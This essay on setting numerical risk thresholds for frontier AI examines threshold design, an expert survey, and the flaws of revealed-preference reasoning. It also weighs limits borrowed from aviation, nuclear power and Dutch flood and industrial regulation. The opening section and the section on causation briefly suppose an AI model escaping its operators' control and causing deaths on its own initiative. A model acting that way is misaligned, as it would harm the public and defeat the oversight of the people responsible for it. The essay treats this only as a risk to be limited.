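# How to Set Acceptable Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI Without Relying on Revealed Preferences

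## What a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI would say

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models. They write text and computer code, help with scientific research and carry out long tasks for users. Governments and developers worry especially about a few very large harms. Terrorists could use a model to make a biological or chemical weapon that kills thousands of people. Criminals or hostile states could use one to attack power grids, hospitals or other infrastructure. A model could also escape its operators' control and do large-scale damage by itself. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

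A company that trains or releases such a model accepts some chance of these harms, whether or not it writes that chance down. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a release that adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon. A risk threshold, which some writers call a "risk tolerance", makes this acceptance explicit. It is a limit, stated as a probability and a severity of harm, above which the risk is unacceptable and the developer must reduce it before going ahead. Thresholds are appealing partly because they are set in advance, since a company with a finished model has strong reasons to decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable.

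### The parts of a threshold

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, offer a short specimen: at most a 10% chance per year that a language model helps somebody damage critical infrastructure. They meant it to show the form, and it leaves a good deal open, such as how much damage counts, where, and compared with what. A complete threshold would be longer. The figures in this one are invented for illustration:

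> Releasing the model must not add more than 1 in 100,000 to the probability that, within 12 months of release, someone uses it to carry out a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people anywhere in the world. The baseline is a world in which the developer does not release the model and every other AI system already on the market stays available.

Each element changes how strict the limit is. Koessler and colleagues work through most of them with examples from older industries.

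A threshold that covers a narrower category of harm needs a lower number to give the same protection. The specimen threshold covers only biological attacks, so a developer could meet it and still add a similar risk through chemical weapons, another through cyberattacks, and so on. Ten such limits at 1 in 100,000 each would permit a total of about 1 in 10,000. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards together, close to the previous total of 90 in a million.

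The period matters in the same way. The US aviation regulator allows a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of flying. Nuclear regulators count by the reactor-year instead. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit the business calendar, but note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop. Under the specimen above, an attack in the third year after release would not count toward the limit, even if the model had made it possible.

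The territory a risk threshold should cover is simpler to define for AI than for a nuclear power plant. The US nuclear regulator looks at people within one mile of a plant when it considers the risk to individuals, and within 50 miles when it considers the risk to society. AI companies sell their services worldwide and a pathogen can spread across borders, so the natural territory for AI is the whole world.

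A threshold also needs to define which harms count as caused by the model. Under the "but for" test that lawyers use, a harm counts if it would not have happened without the model. On its own this test includes too much, because a widely used model will play some small part in an enormous number of events. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could count only direct effects of developing, releasing or using the system. This would include harm to a terrorist's victims but exclude job losses caused by AI. The words "someone uses it" in the specimen narrow the scope further by excluding deaths that a model causes on its own initiative, so loss of control would need a separate threshold.

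The last element is the baseline. Biological attacks were possible before AI, so it makes little sense to hold a developer responsible for all of that risk. The specimen therefore limits marginal risk, the increase that the system causes over a stated baseline. If the yearly probability of such an attack is 20 in 100,000 without the model and 21 in 100,000 with it, the marginal risk is 1 in 100,000, which is exactly the limit. Koessler and colleagues insist on measuring the absolute increase rather than the percentage increase, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

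Choosing the baseline is difficult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. If the baseline is the previous model, ten releases can each add slightly less than 1 in 100,000 and stay within the limit, while the total added risk approaches 1 in 10,000. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. If the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company can justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will.

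### Capability and compute thresholds

Most thresholds now used for AI measure something other than risk. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which specified safeguards become necessary. A training-compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a model receives extra scrutiny.

| Type | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | More than 10^25 operations, as in the EU's AI Act |
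| Capability threshold | What the model can do | The model can give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon |
| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | At most 1 in 100,000 added to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people |

Training compute is easy to measure but a crude guide to danger. Capabilities are closer to what matters, and evaluators can test for them, but they are still only a proxy. The same dangerous ability creates more or less risk depending on how many malicious people can reach the model, how competent they are, and how well society can defend itself. Capability thresholds also tend to be loosely worded. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues, for example, that "meaningful uplift", a phrase common in discussions of biological weapons, describes a real concern but specifies no quantity that anyone could enforce consistently.

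Company frameworks nevertheless rely mainly on capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes each such threshold in one framework as an implicit risk tolerance. A company that says it will add safeguards at a certain level of ability has judged the risk below that level tolerable, without saying how large that risk is. Koessler and colleagues would have companies choose the risk threshold first and use it to help set the capability thresholds.

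### Risk to one person and risk to many

The older industries measure the risk of death in two standard ways, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) gives the usual definitions. Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills a particular exposed person. Societal risk, which covers events with many deaths, is the yearly probability that a single event kills at least a given number of people.

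Many regulators limit individual risk to 1 in a million per year. If 1,000 people live near a chemical plant and each faces exactly that risk, the plant's accidents might, on average, kill one person every thousand years or all 1,000 at once every million years. The individual risk and the average number of deaths per year are the same in both cases, so only a measure of societal risk can distinguish them.

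A limit on individual risk alone would permit many deaths from a technology with worldwide reach. If each of the world's roughly eight billion people faced a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths annually.

Regulators often express societal risk as an F-N line, a limit drawn on a graph of event frequency (F) against number of deaths (N). The Dutch nuclear limit works like this:

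| Deaths in one event | Highest tolerated yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

On the Dutch line, the tolerated probability falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. On a line that gave every death equal weight, it would fall only tenfold, and the tolerated probability of 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 10 million. The steeper Dutch line reflects catastrophe aversion, the judgement that many deaths in one event are worse than the same number spread over many events.

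A threshold can consist of two limits instead of a single cut-off. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A plant with a risk of 1 in 100,000 may run, but its operator must keep looking for ways to reduce the risk. Critics complain that the ALARP test is vague and can hold back innovation.

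### How regulators arrive at a number

All of this defines what the number refers to, but the number itself still has to be chosen. In a review they describe as not systematic, Koessler and colleagues looked at limits in aviation, nuclear power, space flight, shipping and the transport of hazardous materials, and found three main ways of choosing the level.

- **Revealed preference.** Some regulators look at the risks people seem to accept in daily life, for instance when they drive, and infer what they would accept elsewhere.
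- **Other industries' limits.** Most regulators appear to have reviewed the limits already in force in other industries or countries and copied them.
- **Cost-benefit analysis.** A few, chiefly in shipping, have weighed harms against benefits systematically. This is one form of formal decision analysis, which means choosing among options by combining the probabilities of their outcomes with explicit values for those outcomes.

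An older literature on acceptable risk, founded by the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, supplies two more candidates. One is expressed preference, which means asking people what risk they would accept, in a survey, an experiment or a deliberative meeting. The other is professional judgement, which leaves the decision to qualified experts without a stated numerical rule. Engineers often work this way, and so does an AI company when its executives decide that a model is safe enough to release.

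### What AI experts prefer

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how such limits should be set. They invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Respondents rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and about 130 people answered those on justification.

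| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| *Risk thresholds should be based on:* | |
| expert opinion | 0.63 |
| limits from other industries | 0.61 |
| cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| revealed preferences | -0.02 |
| *Thresholds should be set by:* | |
| panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| governments alone | -0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
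| AI companies alone | -1.43 |

The top three methods are practically tied. A gap of 0.04 on a five-point scale is not meaningful in a sample of this size, and all three scores are below "somewhat agree". Support for other industries' limits looks especially weak, because the same experts agreed more strongly (0.82) that those limits might not apply to AI.

Revealed preference clearly did worse, but "rejected" would be too strong, since Schuett and colleagues interpret its score as neither agreement nor disagreement. Respondents were probably split. The statement about revealed preference is not among the five that drew the most neutral answers, and the lowest of those five drew 21.7%, so most respondents must have agreed or disagreed, and their answers roughly cancelled out.

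The questionnaire left out two of the methods described above: basing the limit on what the public says it would accept, and relying on unaided professional judgement. Its "expert opinion" option covered only surveys of the level of risk that a diverse set of experts considers acceptable, which is a kind of expressed preference, with experts in place of citizens. The most relevant question about the public was who should have input into thresholds, and the public scored lowest of the six groups at 0.66, behind academic institutions (1.43), civil society (1.28) and AI companies (1.12). The survey is therefore weak evidence against asking the public, and it gives no evidence of how respondents would have rated public surveys against cost-benefit analysis.

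Respondents had much firmer views on who should decide. The statement that companies alone should set thresholds got the lowest score of all 98, and the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process got the second-highest (1.54). However, the respondents were not a representative sample, and almost a third lived in the United States. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are a good idea.

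Even a firm consensus on methods would leave a very wide range of numbers to choose from, and the choice would need a justification. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison of official limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, a British body treats 1 in 10,000 per year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. For tunnels and fixed installations, the Swiss environment office sets the corresponding limits at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. The invented AI threshold of 1 in 100,000 would fall between the two British limits, but it would be 10,000 times the level the Swiss office treats as unacceptable.

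## Reading acceptable risk from what people already accept

The British and Swiss limits for the same size of accident differ by a factor of 100,000, which is a reason to look for a firmer basis than regulators' opinions. The revealed preference method infers acceptable risk from what people do. According to this argument, people who keep driving, flying and working in mines must think the benefit is worth the risk, and they should be willing to accept a new technology that offers as much benefit for no more risk.

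### Why behaviour looks like good evidence

Behaviour shows what people choose when the choice has real consequences for them. Someone can tell an interviewer that no risk of death is acceptable without having to spend anything on safety. When the same person buys a car, extra safety costs money, so their choice shows how much of it they want at that price.

The economist Walter Oi makes a strong version of this case in *Safety at Any Price* (1977). He points out that people do not always buy the safest ladder, and that they drive small cars instead of larger ones. He argues that each person takes on a risky activity up to the point where a little more of it would add as much in expected accident costs as in benefits. People can buy safety only as part of a job or product, so employers must pay more to fill dangerous jobs, and sellers of hazardous cutting tools must accept lower prices. Economists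 use these wage differences to estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the money people would give up for a small reduction in the risk of death, divided by that reduction.

People's statements about risk are also a poor guide to their behaviour. *Paradoxes of the Safe Society*, a law review article, observes that people who say they loathe some risks increasingly engage in risky behaviour, and explains this as a rational response to living in a safer society. A regulator who relied only on what people say might therefore set much stricter limits than people choose for themselves. Even Otway and Cohen (1975), who are critics of the revealed preference method, list as its obvious advantage in *Revealed Preferences* that it deals with decisions people made in the real world rather than in an artificial laboratory setting.

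### Starr's calculation

Chauncey Starr turned this idea into a calculation in 1969. His paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* argued that society had arrived at acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction, so historical data should show them. Starr wanted to find criteria for national decisions about large technologies. According to Otway and Cohen, his analysis assumed that national accident records are good enough to show consistent patterns of deaths, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to be useful for prediction.

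The method had four steps.

1. **Measure the risk.** For each activity, Starr divided the number of deaths by the hours people spent exposed to it. This puts a rare pastime and a daily commute on the same scale.
2. **Express the benefit in money.** The measure was dollars per year for the average person involved. For electricity, Starr estimated how far national income would fall without it and arrived at about $1,000 per person, almost a quarter of US income per head.
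3. **Plot one against the other.** Each activity became a point on a graph of risk against benefit, with one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones.
4. **Look for a pattern.** If the points fall along a curve, the curve gives the risk that society has tolerated at each level of benefit, and a planner can read off the limit for a new technology.

Starr found that tolerated risk rises roughly with the third power of the benefit, so people tolerate about eight times the risk from an activity that is twice as valuable. This relation appeared in miners' accident rates and wages, and again in the wider set of activities. The curves for voluntary and involuntary activities lay about a factor of 1,000 apart, from which Starr inferred that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

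The third result was that as driving and flying became safer, more people took part, and the risk of driving settled slightly below the risk of death from disease. In a passage that Otway and Cohen reproduce, Starr wrote that this "probably represents a true societal judgement on the acceptability of risk". If so, people unconsciously use the risk of disease as a yardstick for other dangers. *Evaluation of Energy-Related Risk Acceptance* (Hull, 1977) puts the normal risk of death in the United States, averaged over all ages, at 1 in 100 per year, or about one in a million per hour. Disease accounts for most of those deaths, so this is also a rough figure for the risk of death from disease.

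Starr also proposed a floor below which the public seems to lose interest in a risk. Hull reports it as a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, about the risk from tornadoes, earthquakes and floods. The usual limit on individual risk is the same. Hull admits that the figure "seems crass", since it means accepting 200 deaths a year in a country of 200 million people.

Starr warned, among other caveats, that authorities and dogma can distort what the public accepts. Later writers often dropped these caveats, and Otway and Cohen complained that people had begun to treat the curves as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour.

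### What happened when Otway and Cohen redid the sums

Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen, writing for an International Atomic Energy Agency research project, repeated the analysis with the original data, starting with the miners. Only part of a miner's wage is payment for danger, since people in safe jobs also get paid. Basic pay in US coal mining in 1967 was about $2.00 an hour, and guides to setting industrial wages attributed at most 10% of a wage to hazard. When Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2.00 and compared the remainder with accident rates, the third-power relation became roughly a straight line.

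They then fitted curves by computer to the wider set of activities. The voluntary activities gave a power of 1.8. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Nobody had assigned a benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. The other three points gave a power of about six.

| Data | Power | If the benefit doubles, tolerated risk rises |
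|---|---|---|
| Miners, whole wage (Starr) | about 3 | 8 times |
| Miners, wage above $2.00 an hour | about 1 | 2 times |
| Voluntary activities, refitted | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities, refitted without natural hazards | about 6 | 64 times |

The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary activities also cross. At the crossing point, people would tolerate the same risk of either kind, so no single ratio, such as 1,000, can describe the gap between them. Otway and Cohen objected only to the number and still thought that personal control matters to people.

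The benefit estimates were just as unstable. The $1,000 figure for electricity assumed that national income is proportional to energy use. Otway and Cohen tried another reasonable method, starting from the $25 billion that the electricity, gas and sanitary industries together added to the economy. Even if all of that came from electricity, the benefit would be only about $100 per person. They did not say which figure was right, but under a third-power rule, this tenfold difference changes the tolerated risk a thousandfold, which is as large as the gap Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

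The disease yardstick had a simpler problem. Americans drove more as driving became safer, but they were also becoming richer. Participation in motoring grew about sevenfold while inflation-adjusted disposable income per person grew about fourfold. Perhaps more people drove because more could afford a car. Otway and Cohen claimed only that the graph could not show whether this was the reason.

They concluded that the results were "excessively sensitive" to the assumptions and the handling of data, and that a simple mathematical law of this kind was unlikely to exist. They acknowledged that their own power of six was no better as a law, because with so few points, moving one changes the whole curve. They accepted that people weigh perceived benefits against perceived costs, but that judgement is hard to recover from death statistics. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg raised a more basic doubt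 in *Note on Starr's analysis*, an undated single page. The value of an activity has to cover both its cost in money and its risk, and Lederberg saw no logical reason why those two should generally rise and fall together.

### The conditions under which behaviour shows acceptance

Whether people's behavior shows that they accept a risk depends on facts about them and their circumstances, so a better data set would not be enough to fix the method.

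People can accept a risk only if they know how large it is. Accident records give the true death rate, which may differ from the rate people had in mind when they decided. A driver who believes the risk is a tenth of its real size has accepted, at most, a tenth of it. Oi concedes some evidence that people systematically underestimate risks, especially very small ones, but calls most of it anecdotal. He points to a University of Michigan study in which workers ranked dangerous industries in nearly the same order as the official injury statistics. Such a ranking helps someone choose between logging and office work, but it is less useful for setting a threshold, which depends on the size of the risk. To find out how large people believe a risk is, researchers have to ask them, as a group of psychologists did in a 1978 survey that answered Starr.

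People's choices show which risks they accept only if they also have alternatives. Hull is sympathetic to looking at what people do, but calls it naive to say that everyone is free to choose a job, a neighbourhood and a way of getting to work when "real options and full information are limited". Voluntary and involuntary are better treated as two ends of a spectrum. Driving, for example, is hard to classify. Hull cites it as a risk over which people feel some control, but motor vehicles are on the involuntary curve in the 1969 data. Both descriptions are partly true in a suburb without buses, where people have some control over how they drive but may have little choice about whether to drive.

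Coal mining offers more direct evidence. Otway and Cohen found that large mines generally paid better than small ones, even though the small ones had more accidents. If wages compensated miners for danger, the small mines should have paid more. Some of their miners may not have known about the difference, and others may have had no large mine within reach. In either case, the fact that they worked there is poor evidence that they thought the pay was worth the risk.

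A third condition is that the person who chooses must also be the person at risk. Oi is clear that markets fail when others are affected, so a pulp mill's pollution cannot be left to the mill and its workers, nor an aircraft's noise to the airline and its customers. Averages can hide the same problem. When Starr applied the method to the Vietnam War, he considered the risk "as seen by society as a whole", which combines conscripts in combat with the much larger number of people who stayed at home. Selection also distorts the results because, as Oi points out, the people in the riskiest jobs are likely to be those who put the lowest value on their own lives, so the risk they accept is not representative of what everyone else would accept.

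Finally, the method works only if the recorded level of risk deserves to be a standard. By Oi's figures, the accidental death rate in the United States fell from 80 per 100,000 people in 1930 to 56 per 100,000 in 1975. A limit based on the 1930 rate would have been 43% higher than one based on the 1975 rate, and the method gives no reason why either should bind anyone later. Economists who study risk do not assume that prevailing levels are right. *Risk within Reason* describes both markets and government as crippled by inadequate information, with too little effort going into voluntary risks such as cars and diet. Hull adds that one group often takes most of the risk while another gets most of the benefit. The benefits can therefore appear to outweigh the risks in a national total even when they did not for the people who died.

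### From using AI to accepting its risks

More than a billion people use AI. A developer could argue that nobody forces them to, that warnings about catastrophe have been in the news for years, and that people who keep using it must find the risk acceptable. A limit near the present level of risk would then respect their choice.

We can derive a numerical limit from the 1969 results by using the normal risk of death, 1 in 100 per year, as the yardstick for voluntary risks. A worldwide catastrophe would be involuntary for most of its victims, so we divide by 1,000, which gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year on the probability that AI kills any particular person. Across eight billion people, that limit would allow an average of 80,000 deaths a year, ten times as many as the one-in-a-million limit on individual risk would.

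This figure is as sensitive to its assumptions as the originals were. It assumes people are exposed to AI risk around the clock. If exposure means only the time a person spends using AI, and the average user spends an hour a day, the limit becomes 1 in 2.4 million. The estimate of benefits matters even more. One analyst might value AI at $240 a year per user, the price of a $20 monthly subscription, and another at $2,400 because of the time it saves. Under the third-power rule, the second analyst's limit would be 1,000 times looser.

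It is also unclear what activity these people have accepted. Lederberg asked whether an analysis of knives should lump them all together or sort them by blade length and sharpness. "Using AI" covers both a student asking for help with an essay and a biologist working with a model that could help design a pathogen, so the popularity of the first use is no evidence that people accept the risks of the second.

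The risk side of the graph has no data. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that risk thresholds are meant to prevent, and the record is too short for that to be strong evidence of safety. Mass use of chatbots began in late 2022. Even if the probability of catastrophe had been 50% per year, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of getting through four years without one. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below 1 in 100,000 per year would take about 300,000 years without a catastrophe, with the models unchanged throughout. Trial, error and correction worked for cars and aircraft because each accident was small enough for society to learn from it and continue. A society that waited for several AI catastrophes before settling on an acceptable rate would suffer enormous harm first.

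Suppose, however, that the risk were known exactly and that every user had been told. Use would still not show acceptance, because a user cannot avoid the risk by stopping. A motorcyclist who worries about crashes can sell the motorcycle. An AI user who worries that a terrorist will use a model to start a pandemic can cancel her subscription, but the terrorist still has the model. With invented figures, the difference looks like this:

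| | Yearly risk if she continues | Yearly risk if she stops | Risk she takes on by continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclist, death in a crash | 1 in 1,000 | about zero | 1 in 1,000 |
| AI user, death in an AI catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about zero |

The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* reports that US workers earn about $61 more per year, on average, for each additional 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Suppose the AI user in the table feels the same way about risk. She would pay up to $61 a year to eliminate the AI risk, but she has no way to buy that. If she cancelled, she would lose the benefits of AI and still face the same risk, so she will keep using it if it is worth even $1 a year more to her than she pays. We therefore can't tell from her decision whether she thinks the risk is trivial or outrageous, or whether she has heard of it at all.

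Users as a group have some influence because their payments finance the next model. If they all stopped paying at once, the risk would probably fall. But no single user can bring that about, just as one driver can't clean a city's air by leaving the car at home. Choices that people can only make together require a vote, a law or some other collective decision, and individual purchases don't show that one was made.

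Non-users may number as many as seven billion. Saner's *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982) describes people in a similar position, who live near nuclear reactors and dams and fear serious injury from activities that others carry on elsewhere. Someone who lives below a dam can at least consider moving, but a pandemic or a loss of control over AI could reach people who have never touched a computer. Non-users' abstention cannot count as a refusal either, because many of them lack access, money or any need for the product. Their behaviour, like that of users, therefore does not show whether they accept the risk of catastrophe.

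The inference works better for harms that fall on users and that they can avoid. If informed people keep asking a chatbot for medical advice or letting an AI agent handle their email, that is some evidence that they find the risk of bad advice or a leaked message worth taking. Risk thresholds for frontier AI mostly concern harms that fall on other people or that users cannot avoid. Developers' decisions to release models are also behaviour, but they can show at most what the developers are willing to accept.

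### What defenders can reply

The best reply is that every method needs some evidence of what people value. A cost-benefit analysis needs a price for risk, which US agencies take from the wage studies. A payment of $61 for a 1 in 100,000 risk implies $6.1 million per life. Surveys rely on answers that people don't have to act on. Experts who claim to know what level of safety society wants probably learned it by watching what people do. Discarding all the evidence from behaviour would therefore weaken the alternatives.

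This is correct, but it supports a smaller role for revealed preferences than Starr had in mind. Wage studies estimate a price for small changes in risks that workers partly understand and can partly avoid. An analyst can use that price as one input, alongside the probability of a catastrophe, the number of people it would kill and the benefits of the technology. Starr's original method leaves out this analysis and treats the existing level of risk as acceptable.

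People's exposure to a risk they did not choose cannot reveal their preferences. It can reveal what a government permitted, what an industry could get away with, or what nobody knew how to prevent. The one-in-a-million floor, for example, comes from earthquakes, which nobody decided to accept. A defender therefore cannot show that the method accounts for non-users by pointing to the involuntary curve, even though its limit is 1,000 times stricter. The curve is also weak evidence because it is drawn through four points.

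Collective decisions, such as safety rules and public spending, could replace consumer choices as evidence of acceptable risk, but they are inconsistent. The philosopher Mark Sagoff imagines a Martian who rides a bus in Washington, reads the safety notices and concludes that humans fear traffic accidents above everything else. The same humans then drive their own cars without seat belts, while their government spends about $5 million on radiation protection for each life saved. Hull compares a similar figure for nuclear plants with an estimate that halving air pollution would cost about $100,000 per life saved. If both figures revealed society's preferences, society would value a life about fifty times more in one case than in the other. Some of that gap may reflect a difference in how people feel about radiation, and some is probably bad policy, but spending records don't show how much comes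 from each.

Oi offers a more careful version of the method, which bases limits for shared risks only on other shared risks. Acceptable levels tend to be far lower for "communal" risks, which threaten many people together, than for individual ones. Commercial jets, for example, must be much safer than executive jets. Part of the reason is that 200 passengers will together pay far more for a safer aircraft than one executive will. Another is that a society concentrates its risk when it stakes a large part of a city on one installation. To show what happens without this distinction, Oi cites a University of Sussex calculation that nuclear plants could have one explosion every three years and still match coal mines' safety record if they used the value of life implicit in the mines' safety programmes. So even a defender of market evidence has grounds to reject a limit for AI that comes from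 driving or dangerous jobs. The limit would have to come from other technologies that threaten large numbers of people at once, and none of those has the reach of AI.

One more reply concerns consent itself. Saner's article opens with a line from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky: "The dice should be loaded against any 'right' to protection against risk." Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and requiring everyone's consent would stop almost all economic activity. That is a good argument against giving each person a veto. But the authority for the risk of driving comes from a legislative process, not from the number of cars on the road. Legislatures set speed limits, require licences and insurance, and can change the rules when too many people die. AI would need an equivalent process.

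### Past constraint as present consent

Revealed preference counts the risks people already bear as accepted, even though those risks reflect poverty, ignorance, weak unions and lax regulation as well as genuine choices. The analyst therefore does more than report people's own view of acceptable risk, as the method appears to do. The danger faced by miners who had no safer work in 1967 is treated as evidence of how much society will tolerate, and a planner can then use that evidence to justify exposing someone else.

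Courts once reasoned in the same way. Under the doctrine of "assumption of risk", they held that workers who knowingly took a dangerous job had accepted its dangers and could not sue their employer if they got hurt. Hull sees similar reasoning when people compare a new hazard with existing ones as if the current level of risk were inevitable, and calls the doctrine obsolete since workers' compensation laws. The legislators who passed those laws had the same facts as the courts about who took which jobs, but decided that those facts did not amount to consent.

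The problem is worse with AI because a developer can help create the evidence. Every new user would count as another person who accepts the risk, so a company could loosen its own limit by giving the product away or building it into software that people already need for work. The "boiling frog" baselines that Ziosi and colleagues criticise have a similar defect, because they also treat past risk as accepted risk.

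## Copying the limits used for nuclear power, aviation and other hazards

One advantage of borrowing a risk limit from another industry, such as nuclear power, is that an AI company cannot loosen it by signing up more users. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have borrowed from other industries when they needed a limit.

### The case for borrowing

The limits already exist, so a government that adopted one for AI could skip years of argument about how much safety is worth. Regulators have also had to defend them in public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public on its safety goals in the early 1980s, and the Dutch parliament debated flood protection in terms of probabilities before it considered chemical plants.

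Consistency is another reason for copying these limits. Someone who dies in a pandemic that began with an AI model's help has lost as much as someone who dies in a reactor accident. If a government limits the risk a power company may impose on its neighbours, it needs a reason to let an AI company impose more on the same people. Uneven limits also waste money on hazards that are already well controlled, leaving less for those that aren't.

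The limits are also strict, at least from an individual's point of view. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, calculates that constant exposure to an extra one-in-a-million yearly risk of death shortens the average life by about a day.

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, add that industries have often adopted limits only after an accident that drew wide attention. The United States introduced safety rules for federal dams only in 1978, after several dams had failed, including the Teton dam in 1976. AI regulators could learn from other industries' disasters and set limits before AI causes one.

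### The main numbers

The limits come in different units, which matter as much as the numbers.

| Activity | Limit | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems (US) | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Each type of failure that could kill two or more people |
| Nuclear plant (UK) | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Death of a member of the public |
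| Nuclear plant (US) | 0.1% of background risk | Death of people near the plant, from accidents and from cancer |
| Nuclear reactor (US) | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Damage to the core |
| Nuclear reactor (US) | 1 in a million per reactor-year | Large release of radioactive material |
| Hazardous industry (Netherlands) | 1 in a million per year | Death of any exposed person |
| Hazardous industry (Netherlands) | 1 in 100,000 per year for 10 deaths, falling a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths | One accident that kills that many people |

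Even within one industry, limits vary between countries. Behrens and Özcan report that France's limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one.

### Where one in a billion came from

The aviation figure, the best known of these, applies separately to each "failure condition", such as a complete loss of the flight controls. A large aircraft has many failure conditions, so the figure does not limit the overall chance that the aircraft crashes.

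*AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European advisory text, states that about 10% of past serious accidents came from failures of the aircraft's own systems, and that it seemed reasonable to expect new designs to do no worse. This gave a target of one such accident per 10 million flight hours, which implies about one serious accident per million hours from all causes. But nobody could check a design against that target without analysing all the aircraft's systems together. The drafters therefore assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions that could cause such an accident, and allowed each a hundredth of the target rate. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the same steps but presents the target as an improvement on the past record, whereas under the European text new aircraft need only match it.

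One in a billion is therefore the historical accident rate, times the share of accidents due to aircraft systems, divided by a guess at the number of failure conditions that could cause a crash. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, could comply and still have ten times as many crashes from system failures as the drafters intended.

The limit also doesn't cover the other 90% of serious accidents, which had causes other than the aircraft's systems. Some of the worst harms feared from AI would likewise involve a person misusing a model that works as designed. The closest aviation equivalent is a hijacking, and the one-in-a-billion figure was not an estimate of how many hijackings society would tolerate.

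The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not treat the number as sufficient either. It first attached probabilities to system failures in 1982 and reissued its guidance in 2024 alongside a new rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Under the current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, numerical analysis should complement engineering judgement and is generally not enough by itself to show that a catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable". The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and designers must assume that any single part may fail, however unlikely.

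Applying aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour to AI would require a replacement for the flight hour. If the replacement were an hour of use, and a billion people each used AI for an hour a day, the limit would permit one catastrophe a day on average. If it were an hour of clock time, the limit would permit one every 114,000 years on average. The second interpretation is closer to what people mean when they say AI should be as safe as flying, but the aviation rule gives no basis for choosing it.

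### Dykes and filling stations

*Risk is of all Time* (Ale, 2005) traces the Dutch limits to a flood in 1953, when the sea broke through the dykes in the south-west of the Netherlands and killed almost 2,000 people. A government committee then proposed dykes so high that the sea would reach the top only once in 10,000 years. The probability that a dyke would collapse was ten times lower, and the probability that a given resident would drown was ten times lower again, which gives a risk of 1 in a million per year.

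Parliament made the committee's recommendation law. Officials later reused the figure for chemical plants and other hazardous sites, as the most that industrial accidents could add to anyone's yearly risk of death. The figure was also about 1% of the risk of dying on the road in the mid-1980s.

The societal limit began with a rule for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). In 1978 a tank car exploded at one of these stations. Nobody was hurt, but sales of the fuel were about to grow, and the chief environmental inspector did not wait for legislation before telling his staff to refuse a permit unless the surroundings were sparsely populated. The rule allowed no houses within 25 metres of the tank or filling point, at most two between 25 and 50 metres, and at most eight between 50 and 100 metres, with further limits at greater distances.

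A Dutch committee on LPG transport concluded that the country was too small for a policy under which no accident could harm the public. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* (Oostendorp, Lemkowitz and colleagues, 2016) likewise attributes the Dutch interest in calculating risk to the lack of space and the short distances between factories and homes. Officials therefore needed a numerical limit, and they combined the filling-station rule with the limit on individual risk to arrive at 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people.

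They then had to decide how fast the limit should fall as the number of deaths rises. Proposals in the literature ranged from a slope of -1.2, at which the tolerated frequency falls about sixteenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, to -2, at which it falls a hundredfold. The officials chose -2 to reflect people's apparent aversion to large disasters. Whether that aversion justifies a stricter limit is disputed.

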